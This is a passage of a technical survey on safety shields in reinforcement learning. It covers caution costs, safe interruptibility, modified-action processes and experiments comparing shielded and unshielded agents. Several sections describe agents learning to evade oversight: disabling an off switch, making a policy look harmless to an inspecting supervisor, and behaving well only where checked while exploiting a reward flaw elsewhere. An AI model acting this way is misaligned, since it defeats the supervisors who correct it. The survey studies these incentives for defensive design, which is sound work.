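The same argument works for any fixed shield that allows the actions on its list and replaces all others with actions from that list. The best value in the filtered process then equals the value of the best policy the shield allows. Under a perfect filter, that policy is also the best safe policy, so the caution cost is zero.

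The training shortfall disappears only in the limit, and only if the algorithm converges to an optimal policy. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action, is guaranteed to do so. Algorithms that use deep neural networks generally have no such guarantee, so the shield has none to preserve. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that algorithms rarely find optimal policies in continuous spaces.

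So in the limit of training, an agent behind a perfect filter can earn as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem does not cover the reward lost by obeying the specification, because its benchmark already obeys it. It also does not bound training time, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

A perfect filter is also hard to build. According to the paper, the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Its experiments used learned approximations instead, and the filtered agents matched or outperformed the unfiltered ones.

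### What extra caution costs

A shield can be sound without being perfect if its model includes events that never happen. Suppose the car's brake always works, but the shield's model allows the brake to fail once, leaving the speed unchanged for one step.

At speed 1, the safe region shrinks from *d* ≥ 0 to *d* ≥ 1. If the brake fails at *d* = 1, the car rolls to *d* = 0 and can still stop at the next attempt. At speed 2, the region shrinks from *d* ≥ 1 to *d* ≥ 3. A failure at *d* = 2 would take the car to *d* = 0 at speed 2, where it can no longer avoid the wall. A failure at *d* = 3 would take it to *d* = 1 at speed 2, where a working brake can still stop it.

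The table shows the fastest approach that each shield allows from a standstill at *d* = 10.

| Step | Exact shield | Cautious shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* = 9, speed 1 | *d* = 9, speed 1 |
| 2 | *d* = 7, speed 2 | *d* = 7, speed 2 |
| 3 | *d* = 5, speed 2 | *d* = 5, speed 2 |
| 4 | *d* = 3, speed 2 | *d* = 3, speed 2 |
| 5 | *d* = 1, speed 2 | *d* = 2, speed 1 |
| 6 | *d* = 0, speed 1 | *d* = 1, speed 1 |
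| 7 | *d* = 0, speed 0 | *d* = 1, speed 0 |

The car touches the wall at step 6 under the exact shield. Under the cautious shield, it reaches only *d* = 1 at that step and can never touch the wall, because it would have to arrive at *d* = 0 with a speed of at least 1.

How much reward the car loses under the cautious shield depends on where the reward is. If the reward is for reaching *d* = 5, the car loses nothing. If it is at *d* = 1, the car collects it one step later, which reduces its value by 1% when γ is 0.99. If it is for touching the wall, the car loses all of it, however long it trains.

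If the brake really can fail once, the cautious shield is the exact shield for that car, and the lost reward is a specification cost.

### Specifications that tolerate some risk

The theorem of Oh and colleagues requires a failure probability of exactly zero. If the specification allows some risk, a perfect shield may not exist. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example, roughly as follows. A coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always leads to a forbidden state. The total probability of reaching a forbidden state must not exceed 0.5.

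A policy that takes the risky action only in room 1 meets the limit, and so does a policy that takes it only in room 2. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room, so it can leave both policies unchanged only by allowing the risky action in both rooms. But then it also allows a policy that takes the risky action in both, whose total risk of 1 exceeds the limit. Any safe shield of this kind must therefore interfere with at least one of the two acceptable policies. If that policy earns the most, the shield has a caution cost.

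The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this problem because the agent divides its budget before the coin lands. With a budget of 0.5, the agent can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse, and the shield enforces the division the agent chose. Their 2025 paper, which predates that of Oh and colleagues, shows that the best policy in the enlarged process earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. The loss shrinks as the bound β approaches the lowest achievable risk.

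In the 2026 robust version, which handles uncertain transition probabilities, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare the shield only with policies that are safe under every set of probabilities consistent with the data. This excludes policies that are safe in the real environment but not under all of those probabilities, so the near-optimality guarantee does not account for any reward lost because of the uncertainty itself.

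*ProSh* bounds the loss in terms of Δ, the largest error in its learned estimate of risk. If the limit on the expected discounted cost of violations is *d*, a starting budget of *d* + 2Δ is enough to avoid any caution cost. But the actual cost can then be as high as

*d* + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With Δ = 0.01 and γ_c = 0.99, the bound exceeds the limit by 0.02 + 1 = 1.02. Designers can start with a smaller budget to keep the cost down, but they then lose the assurance about reward.

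### The case that filtering costs reward

Oh and colleagues cite several papers for the view that hard safety constraints limit the reward an agent can reach. The papers' arguments are largely compatible with the theorem, because each concerns a situation where one of the theorem's conditions fails.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead of a robot. The robot's learned values, which don't account for the filter, are 10 for driving straight on, 4 for a slight swerve to the left and 8 for a wider swerve to the right. The robot proposes to drive straight on. The filter substitutes the left swerve because it is closer to the proposed action, so the robot gets 4, although the right swerve was also safe and would have given it 8.

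Gros and colleagues' remedy is to choose the safe action with the highest learned value. They prove that this choice is optimal if the values of the safe actions are correct. A pre-shield has the same effect.

In Oh and colleagues' setting, the robot trains with the filter in place and records each result under the action it proposed. It learns that proposing to drive straight on is worth only 4, so it proposes the right swerve instead. Gros and colleagues' objection therefore holds for policies that learn without taking the filter into account, which may also keep proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides. It does not show that every filtered agent must lose reward. Markgraf and colleagues, who include Gros, prove that the best achievable value is the same whether one treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy.

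Learning can still be hard despite that equality. When a filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, they all earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which is closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues show that this can stall training, which adds to the shortfall. To help the agent, designers often penalize each override. This changes the objective, but under a perfect filter it does not lower the best achievable reward, because an agent can propose the best safe actions directly and never incur the penalty. An agent whose actions include random noise may still incur it near the boundary of the safe region, and may learn to stay further away than necessary.

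*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss that can occur even when the shield has perfect safety information. It considers shields that reject unsafe actions until the agent's policy produces a safe one. Suppose the car's policy at *d* = 2 and speed 1 is to accelerate with probability 0.8, and to brake or hold with probability 0.1 each. The shield rejects accelerating, so the car brakes half the time and holds half the time. A standard update still treats each of these actions as having had a probability of 0.1, and this mismatch can lead the algorithm to a worse policy.

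Such a shield also falls outside the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because the filter changes whenever the agent learns. When the agent proposes to accelerate, what happens next depends on how likely its policy is to brake or hold. Yang and colleagues fix the mismatch by using the shielded policy's probabilities in the update, and they prove that their method then converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. The loss they describe therefore comes from the training algorithm, and a better one can remove it.

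*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) points out that a shield built before training, without knowledge of what the agent will learn, can restrict the agent unnecessarily. Its method, REVEL, starts with a simple verified controller as the shield and trains a neural network with that shield in place. It then computes a new verified controller that imitates the improved policy, and repeats the process. REVEL outperformed a version with a fixed shield on 4 of 10 control tasks, by a wide margin on two of them. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives no guarantee for a shield that blocks more than it has to.

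Anderson and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far REVEL's controllers fall short of the best controller of their type. One term in the bound grows with the probability that the shield intervenes and does not shrink with further training. They explain that the network learns nothing useful from steps when the shield acts in its place. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that a lasting loss occurs. In the filtered process of Oh and colleagues, the agent does learn from overrides, because it receives a reward for the action it proposed.

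The objection about caution is the hardest to dismiss in practice, because few designers can compute a perfect shield for a complicated system, and no learning algorithm can earn reward that requires actions the shield always blocks.

### Shields that change during training

Updating the shield can reduce the reward lost to caution, but it breaks the assumption that the filter stays fixed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumption when it states that learning algorithms still converge behind a shield. When the shield changes, the same proposal in the same state can have a different result, so what the agent has learned may no longer be correct. Brorholt and colleagues, who learn the shield's model from data, made the first update after 1,000 episodes in their experiments. In some environments, the reward dropped at that point and recovered as the policy adapted.

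Learning can still converge if the shield is updated a limited number of times. Once the shield stops changing, the filtered process is fixed, and the convergence argument applies to the rest of training if the algorithm can converge from any starting point. From then on, any reward lost to caution is due to the final shield.

How cautious a shield ends up may depend on how much risk its designers accept while it learns. The shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) start with loose bounds on the environment's unknown parameters, so they block many actions at first. The system can update these bounds as it collects data, but only until it has used up a fixed safety budget, after which any remaining unnecessary caution is permanent.

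Convergence is harder to guarantee for a shield that never stops adapting. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests tightening the risk threshold when the agent approaches unsafe regions and relaxing it as the agent improves. If the threshold depends only on what has happened in the current run, designers can add it to the state, as with the violation budget, and the process is fixed again. If it depends on the agent's progress over many runs, the current run does not determine it, and the convergence guarantee does not apply until the threshold settles.

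## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are overridden

In the filtered process of Oh and colleagues, the agent records each result under the action it proposed, so it learns what the shield does to its proposals. Many agents, including the one behind the post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, record the executed action instead. Whether such an agent learns to account for overrides depends on its learning algorithm, sometimes on a single term in the update rule.

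### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse or 1 for going outside to fetch a box. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it gets nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average. A robot that counts the interruptions as part of its task learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

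To avoid this bias, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not to the environment. A separate policy chooses the actions during the interruption. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. A shield's override is an interruption in this sense, often only one step long.

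### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this idea. Their modified-action decision process is an ordinary decision process with one extra function,

P_A(*a* | π, *s*),

which gives the probability that the system executes action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this is simply π(*a* | *s*). For a shield that rejects proposals until a safe one comes up, like the one Yang and colleagues criticise, it is π(*a* | *s*)/Z for safe actions and 0 for all others, where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions.

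The function takes the whole policy as an input, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states or inspects its neural network before letting it act. It also covers unwanted changes, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out commands reliably.

An agent can gain reward by adapting to the override rule in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer or reduce its reward less, for example by disabling an off switch before anyone uses it. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also adopt a policy that avoids triggering an override in the current state, for example by making a network look harmless to the supervisor who inspects it, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Both terms describe the objective that an algorithm optimises. An objective creates one of these incentives if the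 policies it favours depend on the override rule in the corresponding way.

### Whose next action enters the update

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both store an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. When an executed action *a* earns reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, they move the estimate towards

*r* + γ · Q(*s*′, *a*′).

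The algorithms differ in their choice of *a*′, the next action. Suppose the toy car reaches *d* = 2 at speed 1, where its estimates are 8 for accelerating, 5 for holding and 3 for braking. It proposes to accelerate, but the shield brakes instead. The table shows the value each algorithm uses to update its estimate for the action that brought the car there, and the resulting incentives.

| Algorithm | Next action *a*′ in the update | Value used | State incentive | Policy incentive |
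|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the action with the highest estimate | 8 | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | an action drawn from the agent's own policy | 8 | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | the action that the system executes | 3 | yes | no |
| Direct reward maximisation | none | none | yes | yes |

Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest-valued next action, whether or not the shield would allow it, so overrides don't enter the calculation. Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates converge to the values for the same environment without overrides. The agent therefore learns the policy that would be best if the system executed every proposed action.

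In ordinary Sarsa, *a*′ is the agent's next action. With overrides, *a*′ could be either the action the agent chose or the one the system executed, so Langlois and Everitt analyse both versions. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. As the agent explores less and less, that action becomes the one with the highest estimated value, and the algorithm converges to the same values as Q-learning.

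Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action. In the example, it learns that arriving at this state is worth only 3, so it may learn to avoid the state, which is the state incentive. But once the car is there, the algorithm still proposes the action with the highest estimate, as if the system would execute it. It has no policy incentive because it accounts for overrides only at later steps.

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to, because in some environments no policy is best according to the action values it produces. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions. Action 1 ends the run with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The system replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. If the policy sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 has the highest value, so the agent should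 always choose it. But if it always does, its next choice after action 3 is replaced with action 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of action 3 then falls to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, below that of action 1.

Methods that maximise reward directly, such as evolution strategies, try out many policies and favour those that earn the most total reward over whole runs. They do not use estimates for individual steps. The totals include every effect of the overrides, so both incentives apply.

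Orseau and Armstrong had already proved part of this result for interruptions. They showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible but ordinary Sarsa, which uses the executed action in its update, is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, instead uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. They also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

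*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) attributed the difference between the algorithms to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa being on-policy. That distinction is not the deciding factor, because Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores overrides.

### Why a strict shield breaks the proofs

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require that the system execute every action in every state infinitely often. A sound shield never executes the actions it blocks, so an agent that records only executed actions never updates its initial estimates for blocked ones. If these estimates are higher than those for the safe actions, the agent keeps proposing blocked actions forever. If they are lower, it settles on a safe action, but only because of how the programmer initialised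 the estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, an interruption takes effect at step *t* with probability 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, an interruption at step one million would still have about a 7% chance of failing. That failure rate may be tolerable when a supervisor interrupts a warehouse robot, but not when a shield has to keep a car from hitting a wall.

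The shield can instead supply the missing information. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an "informed" agent also updates its estimates for blocked actions, using a reward of −100 for each. Agents without this feedback failed to learn the safety constraints.

### The three-state test

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment whose reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. From the starting state, the agent chooses to do a task either in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it lands in the other one. It then earns one of these rewards:

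| State | Do the task | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Each time the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation before letting it continue. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and the 100 runs of any one algorithm all produced the same policy.

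Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose reality and try to exploit the flaw in both places. Without a supervisor, this would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average, the most that any policy could earn. With the supervisor, the expected return is

0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6.

Empirical Sarsa also tries to exploit the flaw in both places, but its estimates reflect the forced abort that follows in reality. It therefore chooses simulation, where nobody intervenes, and earns

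0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6.

A policy that chooses reality and does the task as intended in both places would earn

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

None of the algorithms ended with this policy. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with it because the rule for breaking ties between equal estimates happened to favour it. They earned close to 2 at first, then less as they learned.

The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest return,

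0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.

The policy behaves well where the supervisor checks it and exploits the flaw elsewhere. Finding this policy took orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms needed.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low returns, because their constant failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. The argument is reasonable for a test in which a forced abort only loses points, but a vehicle whose agent triggers an override at every opportunity relies far more heavily on the shield.

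Two features of this test limit how far its results apply to shields. First, the supervisor judges the real action by what the policy does in simulation, and the evolution strategy benefits when the two differ. A shield that checks the real action removes that opportunity. Second, the supervisor let through some attempts to exploit the flaw. During training, Q-learning and Sarsa took a random action 10% of the time, so in about 7% of simulations the policy did something other than exploit the flaw. These agents could therefore learn that exploiting it in reality earned a reward of 3. An agent behind a sound shield would never observe the reward for a blocked action.

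### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two environments from Leike and colleagues, in which an agent moves around a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. In the off-switch environment, the route passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. The agent can prevent this by detouring to a button that disables the off switch. The designers want it to leave the button alone.

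In the other environment, a flask of whisky worth 5 points stands between the agent and a pile of gold. If the agent drinks it, random actions replace 90% of its later choices, and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the flask. Langlois and Everitt made the grid smaller to speed up learning. Random steps do less harm on a small grid, so they biased those steps away from the gold.

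| Algorithm | Leaves the off switch alone | Avoids the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | yes | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | no | yes |

No algorithm did well on both tests. The off-switch test rewards ignoring changes to one's actions, and the whisky test rewards anticipating them. (Some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies in the off-switch test, probably because of a fixed learning rate.)

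Designers can get both behaviours from one algorithm by choosing which actions it records. If a Q-learning agent records the action it chose before the whisky changed it, the random steps become part of how the environment responds, and the agent learns to avoid the flask. The agent can still record executed actions when someone uses the off switch. This works only if the change to the action depends only on the current state and what the policy does there. In the three-state test, the override in reality depends on what the policy does in simulation, so it can't be treated as part of the environment in this way.

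### What this means for shields

An agent that ignores overrides won't try to get around a shield, either by taking a detour to disable it or by looking for places where it is inactive, because the agent's estimates are the same as if the shield did not exist. For the same reason, it may keep proposing blocked actions however long it trains, and the actions the shield substitutes may be much worse than the best safe action. In the previous section's terms, this is a training shortfall that more training does not remove. It does not contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, which covers an agent that records its proposals.

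An agent that treats the shield as part of the world adapts to it, often in ways designers want. The toy car may learn to slow down early because a sudden override delays it, or learn which safe action to propose in place of a blocked one. But a car can also learn to leave the public road for private land where its shield is switched off, and an agent can learn to find inputs that fool a learned filter, as one did in the video game Road Runner. No adaptation can cause a violation while a sound shield's assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the incentives become dangerous because the agent may earn more reward by making that assumption fail more often.

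Even an agent that takes the shield into account has no reason to avoid overrides as such unless designers penalise them. Hamilton and colleagues compare training with and without such a penalty. Sometimes an agent should plan for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a robot with a scheduled shutdown at 2 a.m. should prepare for it, for instance by not starting a task it would have to abandon halfway.

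### How far the results carry over to deep reinforcement learning

The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which extrapolate from one state or action to others, so an agent's estimate for a blocked action can change even though the system never executes it. Most current algorithms also combine two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. The programmer has to decide which actions each network learns from.

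Knowing whose next action enters the update still helps to predict what such agents learn. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control, draws the next action from the actor's current policy. If it stores executed actions and uses the next action as drawn, its critic resembles Virtual Sarsa. If the programmer passes the next action through the shield first, the critic resembles Empirical Sarsa and can train the actor to avoid states where overrides reduce the return.

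Current advice favours learning from executed actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for critics behind a shield. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained this way estimates the value of the filtered policy, while one trained only on proposed actions generally does not match the transitions that occurred. This warning is correct for a critic meant to value physical actions, but a critic can also consistently value proposals, as in the filtered process, as long as the shield stays fixed. Following the advice can create a state incentive, because a critic for the filtered policy includes future overrides in its estimates.

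Even an algorithm based on Q-learning can learn about overrides if it adds up the rewards of several real steps before it uses an estimate, because the steps after the first include the consequences of the actions actually executed. Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, normally does this. Leike and colleagues limited it to one step in their tests because with three it quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

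Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are the least understood. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a task with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. In this task, the system tends to execute the actions to which the policy gives low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy mostly chose the worst action, which made the system execute the best one, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost equally between the first two actions and earned −0.54. It neither ignored the override rule, as Q-learning did, nor exploited it, as the evolution strategy did. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future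 work.

When a filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, the harm to training also depends on the agent's design. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, the harm was greater for actor-critic agents that treated the filter as part of the policy and computed gradients through it than for agents that treated it as part of the environment. With a suitable penalty on unsafe proposals, the agents that computed gradients through the filter could match or outperform the others.

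*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a state incentive in deep agents. The researchers trained soft actor-critic agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with a simulated expert who could end a run by emergency stop. In one test, the expert stopped any lander that descended too quickly near the ground. Agents whose only objective was to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. In a second test, the expert stopped actions that were clearly worse than its own. Agents trained only to avoid these stops succeeded in 62% of runs, compared with 99% for agents that also stayed close to an earlier policy. When each stop came 32 steps late, the success rates were 1% and 99%.

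Those agents received a penalty for every stop and, as expected, avoided them. A further experiment removed the penalty, so the agents had no reward for avoiding stops and should have kept their earlier policy. But the training software treated each stop as the natural end of the run, after which no more reward could be earned, rather than as an interruption of a run that could have continued. This error was enough to make the agents avoid stops, and their success rate collapsed. A shield that ends a run when it intervenes could have the same effect, even if its designers didn't intend to discourage overrides.

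Agents with memory can respond to overrides in ways the tabular analysis does not cover. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through traffic, using a network with memory of earlier observations. During an override, the actor did not learn from its unexecuted proposals, but the critic kept learning from what happened. Overrides came at random times during training, so the drone could not learn to avoid them.

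The overrides caused harm after they ended. In 15% of matched pairs of simulated flights, the drone crashed after regaining control from an override but did not crash in the same situation without one. The drone's memory was part of the cause. When Conrad and colleagues transferred the memory from an overridden flight into an undisturbed one, leaving the drone's position unchanged, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after each override made matters worse, because it also removed useful information about the traffic.

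Three redesigned networks also received the drone's last proposed action and a signal showing whether an override had replaced it. These networks reduced the rate of these collisions to between 4% and 6%. Conrad and colleagues also tested a supervisor that works more like a shield and may take over when another aircraft comes within 2 metres. They paired each flight with overrides with a matching flight without them. Only the flight with overrides failed in about 47% of all pairs for the original network, compared with 24% to 38% for the redesigned networks.

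## Training experiments that measure reward and violations

Researchers usually test how a shield affects learning by training the same agent with and without it and comparing rewards and violations. In most of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons below, the shielded agent rarely or never violated the specification and ended with at least as much reward as the unshielded one. It earned less reward mainly when the shield was much stricter than the task required.

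### Grid worlds

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains two training demonstrations with its delivery drone. Both use the software's default settings and a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, that accepts a list of forbidden actions.

In the first demonstration, a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone. The shield treats the second drone as an opponent that is trying to collide, and it allows no risk. The shielded agent never collided in five runs, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too, and its final policy earned a similar reward.

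The second demonstration adds wind, which has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. One agent trains without a shield, and three train behind shields that allow a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps. The agents with the 0.03 and 0.05 shields learned faster and earned more reward than the other two. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where a collision is relatively likely. The 0.03 and 0.05 shields also let the drone fly between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. The zero-risk shield forced it to fly around the buildings. The unshielded agent could have flown any of these routes, so it earned less because it didn't learn a better one in training.

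*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports similar comparisons in MiniGridSafe, its collection of small test environments. The paper also uses PPO and averages five runs per setting. In one task, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, where it slips north or south with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Agents shielded with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent ended with a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

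In the other task, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shield allows no risk and assumes the adversary may move in the worst possible way, although the adversary follows a fixed route. This caution did little harm, and the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The adversary kept catching the unshielded agent, whose reward stayed low.

That failure is surprising because, with the same algorithm, the unshielded drone did learn to avoid another aircraft. Longer training or better settings might have narrowed the gap.

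### A simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their optimality theorem on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Their agent controls a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a target inside a walled square without touching the walls or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square.

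They compared two filters that share a backup controller learned in the simulator. The value filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe the situation is, and hands control to the backup when the estimate is too low. The rollout filter is an implicit filter that simulates up to 100 steps and allows an action only if the backup controller can then bring the car almost to a standstill without hitting anything. Since a stationary car is safe in these tasks, this check is valid even if the backup controller is imperfect.

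The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic and were compared with two baselines. The first was soft actor-critic without a filter, where a violation ended the run and the agent lost any reward it could still have earned. The second was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximises reward subject to a limit on expected violations. Each method had five runs.

The rollout filter prevented all violations in both tasks. The value filter allowed some because of errors in its network, but fewer than either baseline did.

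On Goal, the filtered agents earned about as much as unfiltered soft actor-critic. CPO earned much less after the shared budget of 100,000 steps and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and ended with a significantly higher return than all the others. The agent with the value filter ended with about the same return as unfiltered soft actor-critic.

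Oh and colleagues suggest the filter helped more on Circle because the reward encourages high speed close to a wall, so unfiltered exploration often ends in a crash. On Goal, the direct path is often clear, so there are fewer crashes to prevent. They did not test this explanation separately.

The comparison leaves out the training needed to learn the filter. The backup controller trained for 2 million steps, which is 20 times the number used for task training on Goal and about 13 times the 150,000 used on Circle. The violation counts cover only the task training that followed. Designers can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same dynamics and forbidden states, so they don't have to repeat this training for each one. But someone training a real car would still need a simulator, or some other safe way to learn the backup controller first.

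### Strict and permissive shields for several agents

Yang and Yoshida (2026) varied how strict the shield is in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Two or three agents, each with its own target, move at the same time on a small grid and cannot communicate. Each agent sees only the cells within a fixed radius and the rough direction of its target. Two agents collide if they enter the same cell.

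Each agent has its own shield, which tracks the situations consistent with what the agent has seen. The strict version often forces agents to stay where they are, while the permissive version allows them as much freedom as the method can. Sometimes a shield cannot find an action it can guarantee is safe, which counts as a shield failure.

The first test involved no learning. The agents chose at random among the actions available to them, on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles:

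| Agents | Sight radius | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 | strict | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | strict | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

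Without a shield, the collision and success rates add up to 100%, so every run apparently ended in either a collision or a success. With two agents and a sight radius of 1, the permissive shield more than tripled the success rate, although the agents had learned nothing, because it kept runs going until they happened to find their targets. The strict shield prevented collisions just as well, but the agents rarely reached their targets.

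An experiment can also record zero collisions even though the shield sometimes has no safe action to offer. With three agents and a radius of 1, the permissive shield had none in 41% of runs. A real system would need a fallback for those cases, and the fallback would come without a guarantee.

Yang and Yoshida trained two agents with Q-learning on a 3 × 3 grid. The shielded agents never collided. The unshielded ones collided less often as they learned, especially when collisions were penalized, but the penalty also made them slightly less successful at reaching their targets.

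Agents with the permissive shield had the highest success rate, whether the shield was active during training or added afterwards. Trained agents with the strict shield did only slightly better than random agents with the same shield. The strict shield's caution caused its lower success rate, so no amount of learning could make up the difference.

### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

A pre-shield masks unsafe actions. A post-shield can either project an unsafe action onto the closest safe action or replace it with one that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or the backup controller's command.

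Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor hovering in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten runs each and gave every method the same safe region. None of the shielded agents violated the specification. On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward, averaged over the five algorithms.

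The average hides large differences between algorithms. The table shows the mean reward of trained quadrotor agents for three of the five algorithms, with no penalty for overrides. Values closer to zero are better. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions.

| Algorithm | No shield (violation rate) | Replacing at random | Projecting | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 (0.94) | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
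| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 (0.00) | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 (0.95) | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Each of the three methods did best for one of these algorithms. The unshielded results vary even more. With discrete actions, unshielded PPO earned more reward than any shielded agent in the table and had no violations in the final test. The other two unshielded agents were in violation nearly all the time. Unshielded TD3's poor result in the final test is puzzling, because it had converged faster than the other unshielded agents during training, so the gap between it and the shielded agents is a poor measure of what a shield adds.

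Krasowski and colleagues suggest reasons for the weaker average results of projecting and masking. Projecting puts the system on the boundary of the safe region, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no safe actions left to choose from. Small numerical errors can also leave the projection without a solution, so projecting needs a fallback.

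Masking is simple when the actions are discrete. For continuous actions, the researchers had to devise their own version, which requires the allowed actions to form a box centred on the full range of actions. Such a box fits safe regions of other shapes poorly, so the mask also blocks some safe actions.

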